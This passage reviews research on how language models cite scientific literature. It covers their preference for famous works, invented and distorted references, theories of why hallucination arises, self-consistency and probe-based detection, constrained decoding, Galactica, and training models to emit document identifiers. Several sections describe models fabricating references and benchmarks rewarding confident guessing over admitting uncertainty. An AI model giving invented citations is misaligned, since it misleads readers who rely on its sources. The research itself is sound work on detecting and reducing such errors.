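These studies asked models for facts that a database can check. Writing a whole reference list also requires choosing which works to cite. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's choices with those of human authors. They gave the model the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of each of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as the paper had, nearly 275,000 in total.

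About 43% of GPT-4o's references matched a real work. Of these, roughly 90% were among the 10% most cited works of their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%. The share in the top 1% was more than twice that of the human references.

Only 8.8% of the real references GPT-4o generated for a paper appeared in the paper's own reference list, but its real references were about as close in subject to the paper as the ones humans chose. GPT-4o also tended to cite papers with short titles and few authors. Algaba and colleagues expected this, since longer strings are harder to learn and reproduce correctly.

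The works on a model's list also cite one another in much the same way as those on a human list. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) treated each list as a network of works linked by citations. They trained a classifier to tell GPT-4o's networks from human ones using only features such as the number and clustering of links. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method distinguished human lists from random papers in the same field about 90% of the time.

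The titles made the difference much easier to detect. A classifier that used numerical representations of their meaning reached 83%, and neural networks that combined these representations with the links reached 93%. Results were similar for lists from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the simpler classifier reaching about 77%. Mobini and colleagues did not establish which aspects of the titles made the models' lists detectable. These might include the preferences for famous works and short titles, or something else about the subjects the models choose.

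Both studies asked for references for a whole paper, but authors usually cite a work to make a particular point. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed sentences with citations from 1,746 papers at language technology conferences and asked six models to write replacements. Each model saw the neighbouring sentences and had to name as many works as the original sentence cited. All the papers appeared after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

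For citations of the same type, the models generally chose works 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the humans' choices. The difference was largest when the sentence cited a work as support. It was much smaller when the sentence disagreed with the work or contrasted it with the citing paper's own work, and two models chose slightly less cited works than humans did. But in these sentences, the models chose works 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the humans' choices. This age gap remained when Liu and colleagues considered only works old enough for the models to know.

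The replacement sentences were also less critical. Human authors used 19% of their citations to draw a contrast, compared with 11 to 17% for the models. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed its tone, so poor recall is unlikely to be the main reason for this difference.

### Is this a bias?

Human reference lists are a poor standard for fair citation. Well-known papers attract further citations partly because they are already well known, which sociologists call the Matthew effect, and the models favour such papers even more than humans do. Human authors also favour people they know, a bias the models mostly lack. Liu and colleagues found that, among authors whose collaborations they could trace, humans cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10% of cases, compared with 0.5 to 1.6% for the models.

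A famous work may also be the right one to cite. If a paper uses a standard method, the work that introduced that method is probably highly cited, and a model would be right to cite it. Algaba and colleagues compared the models' references with the papers' original references and measured how close they were in subject, but they did not test whether each work would support a particular claim. A low overlap with the original list therefore does not show that the model's references were worse.

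The skew toward famous works matters little for checking a claim but a lot for crediting authors, because a model that recalls only those works would leave out most of the people who contributed.

The word "bias" also suggests that the model favours famous works, which these experiments can't establish. Only real works have citation counts, so the comparison excludes the more than half of GPT-4o's references that matched no real work. If the model generated references to obscure and famous works equally often but got only the famous ones right, the remaining references would still look biased towards famous works.

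Algaba and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing GPT-4o's real references with an equal number of the most cited works from each human list. GPT-4o's references were still more highly cited, so the model was not merely recalling the most cited works on the human list. It may still have named famous works because they were the ones it could remember.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that failed recall does not fully explain the skew. If it did, we would expect the models with the fewest real references to show the strongest skew. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had both the largest share of references that matched a database, 82%, and the largest citation ratio, 4.5.

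Researchers can separate a model's preferences from its memory by giving it the candidate references. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) did this to study the effect of author gender. The study gave four models up to 48 real references from each of 660 papers across 22 fields, with titles and abstracts, and asked them to select the most relevant. It replaced the authors' names with invented male or female names, so that the same work appeared under both.

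GPT-4o selected works with male names disproportionately often when the list contained unequal numbers of men and women. The Claude models mostly favoured whichever gender was in the majority. With equal numbers, no model showed a significant preference. Since every candidate was in the prompt, failed recall can't explain these results.

He did not test whether models prefer famous works. A similar experiment could do so by giving a model equally relevant works with different citation counts and checking whether it still picks the famous ones when it doesn't have to remember any.

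## Why do models invent references, and can they tell?

Most invented references are blends of real ones. A model predicts a reference piece by piece, and where it hasn't memorized the next piece, it writes a plausible one. Models have some information about which of their references are false. For example, they tend to give inconsistent answers when asked who wrote a work that doesn't exist. Checking for this inconsistency can remove many invented references from a list, but not all.

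### How a model assembles a reference

Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method. The model cited a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. The article doesn't exist, but most parts of the citation have real counterparts. A 2005 article is called "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis", Chitturi and Raghunathan are marketing researchers (though their initials differ from those in the citation), and the cited journal exists.

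The invented title follows the real one for four words and then departs from it. This is what we would expect from a model that writes from left to right. If the authors come first, the probability of the whole reference is

$$P(\text{authors}) \times P(\text{year} \mid \text{authors}) \times P(\text{title} \mid \text{authors, year}) \times \dots,$$

where every factor also depends on the request. Each part can be likely given the earlier ones even if no document contains the combination.

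The same process also attaches wrong details to real works. GPT-4.1 gave the correct title of a well-known paper on Switch Transformers, but listed only one of its three authors, along with four people who didn't write it. The paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation has over 12,000 citations, and GPT-4.1 recalled its title but named the wrong journal and dated it 2023 instead of 2020.

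### What GPT-4.1 remembered about 100 papers

The last two examples come from a test in which Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 were real works with at least one wrong detail, and 17 did not exist.

A companion paper on the same references, Niimi (2025), *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, reports that GPT-4.1 recalls works with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word. Niimi compared each generated reference with the real one using cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning based on their numerical representations. Among the real works, this score had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. It rose most steeply at around 90 citations and clustered near its maximum of 1 above roughly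 1,000.

"Almost word for word" is too strong, because half of the references had more than about 818 citations but only 15 of the 100 were entirely correct. Most of the well-cited references therefore contained an error too. The similarity score can miss these errors because a wrong year or page number barely changes the text's meaning. The 1,000-citation threshold is better read as the point above which GPT-4.1 often got most of a reference right.

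Accuracy also varied between the parts of a reference. Among the 68 partly wrong references, the title and first author became more accurate as the paper's citation count rose, starting from fairly low counts. The co-authors and journal were rarely right below about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in all kinds of text, but page numbers appear almost only in reference lists.

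The year had almost no correlation with citations (0.04). Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when the topic was popular, but the model may instead have been following the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a template with the year 2023 filled in. The wrong year is 2023 in all four error cases that Niimi prints.

Models can also make errors when citing famous works, because these may resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative Adversarial Nets" in 2014 and "Generative Adversarial Networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 combined Goodfellow's usual coauthors, the earlier title and the later journal into a reference to a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi calls this memory interference and compares it, only as an analogy, to a type of neural network in which similar stored patterns can merge.

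These findings come from one model, one field and 100 references. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, each at higher and lower reasoning settings. According to Niimi, these models also invented references, in a larger sample of 1,000. The problem therefore isn't limited to one model, but we still don't know whether the citation thresholds apply to other models.

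A larger test of older and smaller models supports the idea that some reference fields are harder than others. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references from nine open models on 50 computer science topics. When they asked for 15 references at a time, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, got 40% of titles, 41% of years and 39% of venues right, but only 13% of author lists. It got every field right in 8% of its references. In most of the models, years were about as accurate as titles, which is another reason to doubt that models hardly learn years.

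Chen and colleagues also found that the first two references in a list were the most accurate and that accuracy then fell sharply. The models may start with the works they remember best. This could be why Xu and colleagues saw no consistent effect of list length in their audit, since their shortest list already had ten references.

### Facts that appear only once

Some invention follows from the way models are trained. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for calibrated models and arbitrary facts, which are facts that can't be worked out from a rule, such as what somebody had for lunch. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text at about that rate. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration.

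Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in a training corpus appear exactly once. By a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing, that share is a good estimate of the chance that the next birthday in similar text will be one the corpus doesn't contain. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. But each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. In general,

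$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact. The small terms shrink as the corpus grows and as false alternatives outnumber true facts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive this from a more general result. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random plausible errors, in which the model's own probabilities decide which is which. If the model's probabilities misclassify a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the test, its rate of generating errors satisfies

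$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $V$ is the set of valid statements, $E$ is the set of plausible errors and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. A model that can't separate true statements from plausible false ones will therefore generate false ones, even if its training data contains no errors. This version also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know", which the 2023 theorem left out. The 2023 theorem also defines truth unusually narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it counts a statement as a fact simply because the statement belongs to the distribution of documents that the training data comes from.

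Kalai and Vempala argue that there is no statistical need for models to invent references if most references occur more than once in the training data. Most probably do, because authors want people to find their work, and even an uncited paper usually appears on a CV, a university page and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause instead, since a model has to store a great deal besides bibliographies.

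The evidence from references fits this fairly well. Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall references better, and GPT-4.1 made mistakes about papers with thousands of citations, which must have appeared many times in its training data. But the exemption probably doesn't extend to every reference. Zhong and colleagues found that papers with up to four citations hardly appeared in two open training corpora, and very recent papers may not appear at all. Even when many texts mention a paper, only a few of them may give its page numbers.

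The theorems also don't show that every model has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would make no errors but would not be calibrated. Post-training can move a model in this direction.

### Why models guess

According to Kalai and colleagues, that later training often rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

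They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p > t$. With a target of 50%, the model that is 20% sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by guessing and should abstain.

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it invents less. None of the ten benchmarks tests references specifically, so the argument also depends on guessing carrying over from exam questions to bibliographies. That seems plausible, especially since many requests leave little room to abstain. Niimi let GPT-4.1 leave uncertain fields blank but still asked for five papers. Even when Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, the models cited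 many that didn't.

### Asking the model about its own references

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. This disagreement is a sign that the model was guessing.

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had already applied this idea to references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had six models list five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched Bing for each exact title and counted it as invented if nothing came up. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and the other models between 59.6% and 76.7%.

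They then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. In the direct method, they asked whether the work exists, generated ten answers to each question, and used the share of yeses as the score. In the indirect method, they used three separate sessions to ask who wrote the work, so that the model couldn't see its earlier answers. The same model then estimated how much the lists of authors overlapped, and the average overlap was the score. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare their stories.

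For GPT-4, the best direct question reached an AUC of 0.887 and the indirect method 0.878. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The indirect method did better than direct questions for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two methods worked best for every model. Neither method worked well for the smaller Llama models.

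The indirect method fails when an invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, all three times it was asked, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also reject a real work if the model has learned the title but not who wrote it.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better ways of generating text might reduce invented references without changing how models are trained. This is reasonable for GPT-4, since its answers contained information it had not used when it wrote the list.

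### Do newer models do better?

More recent experiments suggest why this test works, though they don't repeat it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and when training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce answers before the ability to recognise them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same gap on stock prices and basketball scores. A model may therefore recognise a reference it couldn't have recalled unaided.

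However, models also make mistakes when recognizing correct answers. After Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models generated only the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. The researchers also note that a plausible wrong answer is harder to reject than an absurd one, and a model's invented references are nearly always plausible.

A newer model can also think for longer before it answers. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the details and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without search. The share of references that matched a real work rose from 78.3% at low reasoning effort to 84.8% at high effort.

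One possible explanation is that the model used the extra time to check its references. Remarks expressing caution or describing checks appeared more often in its reasoning summaries at high effort. But within each effort level, lists with more of these remarks were not consistently more accurate, so a reader can't use them to pick out the good lists. The model may still have done checks that don't show up in the summaries, which leave out much of its reasoning.

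In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the ordinary version, getting 0.4% of references entirely right compared with 2.9%.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B as it processed each field of a reference. The probes distinguished correct fields from incorrect ones with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92. A probe trained on one field did hardly better than chance on another, which counts against a single internal signal for "this reference is false". When the researchers suppressed small sets of neurons linked to errors in particular fields, accuracy improved.

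The probes may partly respond to how the text looks, such as an unusually short list of authors. They already worked well in the first few of the model's 64 layers, where the model has done little processing, and the probe for years worked best in the second layer.

### Filters that need no database

In the 2026 audit, Naser tested three ways to remove invented references without looking them up. One keeps a reference only if several models give it in answer to the same request. Another repeats a request to one model three times and keeps the references that recur.

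| References kept | Share confirmed as real |
|---|---|
| Named by only one model | 16.5% |
| Named by two models | 87.4% |
| Named by three or more models | 95.6% |
| Named once in three runs of one model | 28.6% |
| Named in at least two of three runs | 88.9% |

Both filters work for the same reason as the indirect questions: different attempts can produce the same real work, while invented references vary. But the numbers probably overstate how well the filters work. As noted earlier, Naser's totals seem to include references that models copied from lists of candidate papers in the prompt. All the models saw the same lists, so these references would recur across models and runs even if no model recalled them from training.

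Even with clean data, filtering by agreement between models favours famous works and throws out real but obscure papers that only one model recalls. It can also let through an invented reference that has already spread through published papers, since several models may have learned it from their training data.

The third filter is a classifier based only on the text of the reference. Its 27 features include the number of authors and the length of the journal name, and it reached an AUC of 0.876. Invented references tended to have fewer authors, and only 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of confirmed ones. On models whose references were not in its training data, the average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

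This classifier doesn't use the model's knowledge. More than half of the references Naser labelled as hallucinated were probably real papers with faulty details, so the classifier may not be detecting invention in the strict sense. It partly learned to tell well-recalled references from badly recalled ones.

### Why these checks don't test support or origin

None of these methods takes the claim as an input. They check whether a title exists, who wrote it, or whether another model also names it, so their results don't depend on the sentence the reference is attached to. If a model cites a famous paper on image recognition for a claim about the Moon, every model will still confirm that the paper exists and list the same authors.

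The filters also can't show where the model learned the claim. A famous paper may appear in the training data only in other papers' bibliographies, while the model learned the claim from an obscure report whose author it can't name. In that case, the filters would keep the famous paper and discard the true source.

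## What did earlier models learn from source labels in their training text?

The position of a source label largely determines what a model learns from it. Models that had to produce a label after reading a question or passage learned to name sources, though often the wrong ones. When the label came before the text, models used it to help predict the text, but they got no practice at naming the source. None of the projects described here tried to make a model cite all of its pretraining documents.

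### A model in place of a search index

In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google (2021) proposed a single model that would both answer questions and cite its sources. They complained that language models learn statements such as "the sky is blue" but not which documents contain them. Their "corpus model" would learn how words relate to documents as well as to other words, and could output either. Asked about the health benefits and risks of red wine, it would write an answer that cited documents in its training corpus.

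They thought a single model could learn to write the answer and its citations together, or a separate step could add citations to a finished text. They expected the first approach to be harder but to work better, because citations added afterwards may not fit the text.

Metzler and colleagues did not build either version. One obstacle they foresaw was that the model's output layer would grow with the corpus if every document got its own token, so they suggested spelling out identifiers in smaller pieces.

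### Searching from memory

A year later, some of the same researchers built the part of this model that finds documents. Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*, used T5, a family of Google language models, and a set of questions that are each paired with the Wikipedia article that answers them. They mixed two kinds of training examples:

- The model reads the first 32 tokens of an article and writes the article's identifier.
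- The model reads a question and writes the identifier of the article that answers it.

The first kind covered every article, including those needed for the test questions. The second kind used only the training questions. In the test, the model read a new question and, without a search index, wrote an identifier rather than an answer.

The most successful identifiers were numbers that reflect an article's subject. A program sorted the articles into ten groups by meaning, then kept splitting each large group into ten smaller ones. An article's digits record the groups it was placed in. Two articles about the Moon might be numbered 4071 and 4078, so a model that gets the first digits right has narrowed the search.

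The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, ranked the right article first among about 228,000 for 40.4% of the questions. A dual encoder, a standard search method that represents questions and articles as vectors and finds the closest match, did so for 24.3%.

However, 40.4% is the model's peak score. As it trained on new articles, the model forgot earlier ones until it saw them again, and Tay and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest validation score. At the worst point in this cycle, the score was 12.2%, and the midpoint between the two is 26.3%. The midpoint for Hits@10 is 50.2%, well below the dual encoder's 67.3%. Judged by these midpoints, the model was about as good as the dual encoder at picking one article and worse at producing a list of ten.

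The model gave the right identifier 92% of the time when it was given the opening of an article, much more often than when it was given a question about the article. It had therefore learned which identifier belonged to which text, but often couldn't use that link to answer questions about the text's content.

### Restricting the model to real titles

Tay and colleagues let their model write any identifier, including nonexistent ones. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020) had already shown how to prevent invalid output with constrained decoding. The method stores all valid titles in a prefix tree, in which titles that start with the same words share a branch. At each step, the model can choose only a token that continues a valid title.

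Suppose the list contains three titles: *Fun Facts About Mars*, *Fun Facts About Tides* and *Phases of the Moon*. If each word is one token, the tree allows these choices:

| Written so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fun, Phases |
| Fun | Facts |
| Fun Facts | About |
| Fun Facts About | Mars, Tides |
| Phases | of |
| Phases of | the |
| Phases of the | Moon |

Suppose the model would otherwise cite *Fun Facts About the Moon*, which is not on the list. It gives "Fun" a probability of 30% and "Phases" 10%, so it starts with "Fun". After "Fun Facts About", it gives 90% to "the", 2% to "Mars" and 1% to "Tides". The program sets the probability of "the" to zero, so the model writes "Mars" and cites a book on the wrong subject.

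Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial titles and comparing their total probabilities. If the remaining words are nearly certain, *Fun Facts About Mars* scores about 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 and *Phases of the Moon* about 0.1, so the search returns the second title, which is real but may still be the wrong source.

The method works with large lists. In *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, the tree for about 6 million Wikipedia titles takes up some 600 megabytes. Researchers still use the method to find papers. *GRAFT* (2026) keeps 50 candidates at each step and returns all of them in ranked order. When several papers share an identifier, *GRAFT* lists them all.

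### Galactica and the citations in scientific papers

Scientific papers already contain source labels in the form of citations. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) used these to train Meta's language model for science. Their corpus had 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from papers and abstracts. They replaced each citation in the running text with the cited work's title and its first author's surname, between two special markers. To get a citation from the trained model, a user ends a passage with the opening marker, and the model fills in a title.

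Because the citation follows the passage it belongs to, ordinary next-token training gives the model practice at predicting the source from the text. Taylor and colleagues tested this on 644 machine learning methods and datasets, 110 concepts from other sciences, and 1,869 passages from papers held out of training. The model had to name the paper that introduced each method, dataset or concept, and the work the authors had cited in each passage.

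| System | Machine learning concepts | Other concepts | Passages from papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Best search method tested | 30.9% | 17.3% | 8.2% |

The score for passages probably understates how often the citations were appropriate, since the test accepts only the work the authors chose.

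Taylor and colleagues could also count how often their own corpus mentions each work, which most later studies of famous and obscure papers had to estimate. They trained two models with 6.7 billion parameters, one with titles as identifiers and one with arbitrary codes made of letters and digits, and asked for the papers that introduced 1,705 machine learning methods:

| Mentions of the paper | Titles: correct | Titles: nonexistent | Codes: correct | Codes: nonexistent |
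|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 38.8% | 3.0% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 63.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% |

The remaining answers named a real but wrong paper. Codes nearly eliminated invented references, but for papers mentioned only once, the model with codes named a wrong paper 94.7% of the time. Titles helped most with rarely mentioned papers, perhaps because the model can guess part of a title from the name of the method but has to memorise an arbitrary code. The advantage of titles disappeared once papers were mentioned often enough.

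Galactica's citation predictions were also biased towards famous works. Taylor and colleagues compared how often the corpus mentions the works Galactica predicted and the works authors had cited. The bias was weaker in larger models, but some of it remained in the 120-billion-parameter model.

Galactica learned which work an author would cite at a given point, which can differ from the document the model learned the fact from. If it learned a fact from a review article that cites the original study, its training rewarded it for naming the original study rather than the review.

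### An answer with a Wikipedia address

Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) came closer to what Metzler and colleagues had proposed. In *Attributed Question Answering*, they trained PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to answer a question and give the URL of a Wikipedia page in the same output. Another model had generated some of the training questions from Wikipedia sentences. PaLM named the page without searching, and a keyword method then picked the best-matching paragraph on that page.

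Five people judged each of 1,000 answers, and an answer passed if a majority found that the paragraph fully supported it. Bohnet and colleagues compared PaLM with systems that search before or after answering:

| System | Matches the reference answer | Supported by the cited paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Names a page from memory | 50.1% | 46.0% |
| Answers first, then searches | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| Searches first, then answers | 41.1% | 65.5% |

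The system that named pages from memory matched the reference answer most often, but its citations gave its answers the least support. One reason the two scores diverge is that a supported answer may differ from the reference answer, either because the reference is out of date or because the question has several good answers.

The 46.0% may also understate how well PaLM named pages, because a citation failed if PaLM chose the right page but the keyword method chose the wrong paragraph. Bohnet and colleagues did not report how often that happened.

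Wikipedia, however, is unusually easy to cite. A page's URL contains its title, so a model that can identify a question's subject can often construct the URL without having memorized that the page contains the answer. This shortcut wouldn't work for most of the web, where thousands of pages cover the same subject and URLs are less predictable.

### Labels in front of the text

Other researchers added source labels to improve their models rather than to produce citations. The idea goes back at least to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put a code, such as the source website, in front of each document. Users could then steer the model's writing by starting a prompt with one of the codes.

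In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao and colleagues tested whether such labels also help a model learn. For the first 90% of training, each document began with its website's domain name. For the last 10%, they left the labels out so that the model would also work without them.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, one percentage point higher than an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, though they argue that repeated runs would vary little.

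The final phase without labels was essential. A model that saw labels throughout training averaged only 50.3% when tested without them, presumably because it had come to rely on them.

The labels still worked as hints after training. When Gao and colleagues put the address of the trivia site Fact Monster in front of commonsense questions, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9%. Using the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, instead lowered it to 53.6%.

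The label didn't need to identify the website. Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same average of 56.7%, and replacing it with a two- or three-word topic written by another model gave 56.6%. The label seems to matter because it marks which documents belong together.

The gains also varied between benchmarks, and on three of the ten the labelled model did slightly worse. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial languages to look for a reason. They generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. A label in front of a string revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. In the labelled training sets, they hid the labels on half of the strings. They then had the models complete strings without labels.

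Given the first five symbols of a string, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 7% for the model whose labels had revealed three choices and 0% for the one whose labels had revealed five. Given 25 symbols, the three models scored 82%, 88% and 83%, respectively. Training with labels therefore hurt performance when the prompt was too short to show which grammar applied, and helped somewhat when it was long enough.

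This fits the results on real text, because Gao and colleagues usually included five worked examples in each prompt, which gave the model plenty of context. Those results don't test this directly, though, and real websites differ from one another less systematically than the 32 grammars do.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found that models can also learn to absorb more from text tagged as reliable. Gao and colleagues suggest that something similar might explain their gains, since a model that can tell websites apart may learn to give more weight to the useful ones, but they did not test this.

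### Why the hint does not become a citation

A model that has learned to trust one website more than another must have some information about sources, so we might expect it to be able to name them. The training objective shows why it usually can't. If a label $u$ stands in front of a text $x$ with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the model's log-probability for the whole sequence is

$$\log P(u) + \sum_t \log P(x_t \mid u, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

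The sum rewards the model for using the label to predict the text. The first term would reward it for predicting the label, but Gao and colleagues left that term out because early trials with it gave slightly worse results. Higuchi and colleagues also left it out, so neither group's models were trained to write labels.

Including the term would not have helped much with citation. The label comes first, so the model would have to predict it without any of the text, and could learn only which websites are common. Citing a source requires $P(u \mid x)$, the probability of the label given the text.

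In principle, we can calculate this from what the model has learned, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(u \mid x) = \frac{P(u)\,P(x \mid u)}{\sum_{u'} P(u')\,P(x \mid u')}.$$

To find a claim's source, we would put every possible label $u'$ in front of the claim and check which one makes the claim most probable, allowing for how common each label is. This is feasible for a few dozen websites, but if each of several billion documents had its own label, it would take billions of runs per claim. The model doesn't do this calculation by itself when someone asks it for a source.

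Tay and colleagues tested the effect of direction in a smaller experiment with 86,000 articles and arbitrary numbers as identifiers. When the model was trained to produce an article's identifier from its text, it ranked the right article first for 13.5% of new questions. Training in both directions gave 13.2%. Training only to produce the text from the identifier gave 0%, the same as no training on the articles. This is the most direct evidence that a label in front of the text doesn't teach a model to cite, although the collections were small compared with pretraining data.

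In the artificial-language experiments, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the label from a model's internal activity as it processed an unlabelled string. After five symbols, the classifiers did about as well as chance on the models whose labels had revealed three or five choices, and clearly better on the model trained without labels. Most of this gap had closed after 50 to 100 symbols. A claim that needs a citation is often a single sentence, so putting labels in front of the training text could even make the claim's source harder for a model to recognise.

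Domain names would also make poor citations, since a reader can't check a fact about the Moon against "Wikipedia" as a whole. Full URLs would be precise enough, but Gao and colleagues found that using them instead of domain names raised the benchmark average by only 0.1 points. Developers who want only a better model therefore have little reason to use them. Khalifa and colleagues, who wanted citations, put their identifiers after the text.

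## How can a model be trained to link a fact to a document identifier?

A model can learn which document a fact came from if its training text repeats the document's identifier after every sentence and presents the sentences in several orders. Khalifa and colleagues showed this with a small model and a corpus of invented facts. When the model answered a question correctly, it also picked the right document from 100,000 candidates 47% of the time. Giving the identifier only once, at the start or end of each document, failed unless the model recited the document before citing it.

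### A corpus of invented people

The BioCite corpus contains only facts about invented people, so a model can't have learned them during pretraining. Each fact appears in exactly one document. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) used similar biographies to study how models store knowledge, and Khalifa and colleagues recreated that paper's dataset because it wasn't public.

Each biography contains six facts: the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. A program chose these at random from lists, such as 199 cities and 284 companies, so knowing one fact doesn't help predict another.

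To write a document, the program picked between two and four people and took a random number of facts about each. The 100,000 documents contain about 408,000 facts, one per sentence. An average document has four sentences and 57 tokens. Its identifier consists of the first three letters of each person's surname, in random order. Here is an invented example in the same format:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
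| Document | Nora Whitfield works at Siemens. Nora Whitfield was born in Tampa. Tomas Kerr studied Geology. Tomas Kerr was born on March 3, 1961. |
| Identifier | ker-whi |
| Question | What did Tomas Kerr study? |
| Correct output | Geology, then ker-whi |

Every sentence repeats the full name, so the model never has to work out whom a "she" or "he" refers to.

### The two training stages

Khalifa and colleagues started with TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. They then continued its pretraining with ten passes over BioCite. The objective was

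$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(\hat{x}^{(i)}; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $m$ is the number of documents and $\hat{x}^{(i)}$ is document $i$ with its identifier inserted. This is the usual next-token objective, and only the text is different. What the model learns about sources therefore depends on where the identifier goes. For a document with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and identifier $c$, Khalifa and colleagues compared four versions:

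| Placement | Training text | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|
| No identifier | $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_k$ | Predicting the text |
| Start | $c, s_1, s_2, \dots, s_k$ | Predicting the text from the identifier |
| End | $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_k, c$ | Predicting the identifier from the whole document |
| After every sentence | $s_1, c, s_2, c, \dots, s_k, c$ | Predicting the identifier from one or more sentences |

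Packing several documents into one training sequence severely hurt citation, because the model linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents. At 57 tokens per document, a sequence of 1,000 tokens would hold about 17 documents, and the model would predict the last identifier with 16 unrelated documents in its context. Those documents would be absent from the context when someone later asked a question.

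Khalifa and colleagues therefore changed the attention mask, which determines the earlier tokens the model can use at each position, so that the model could predict an identifier only from text in the same document.

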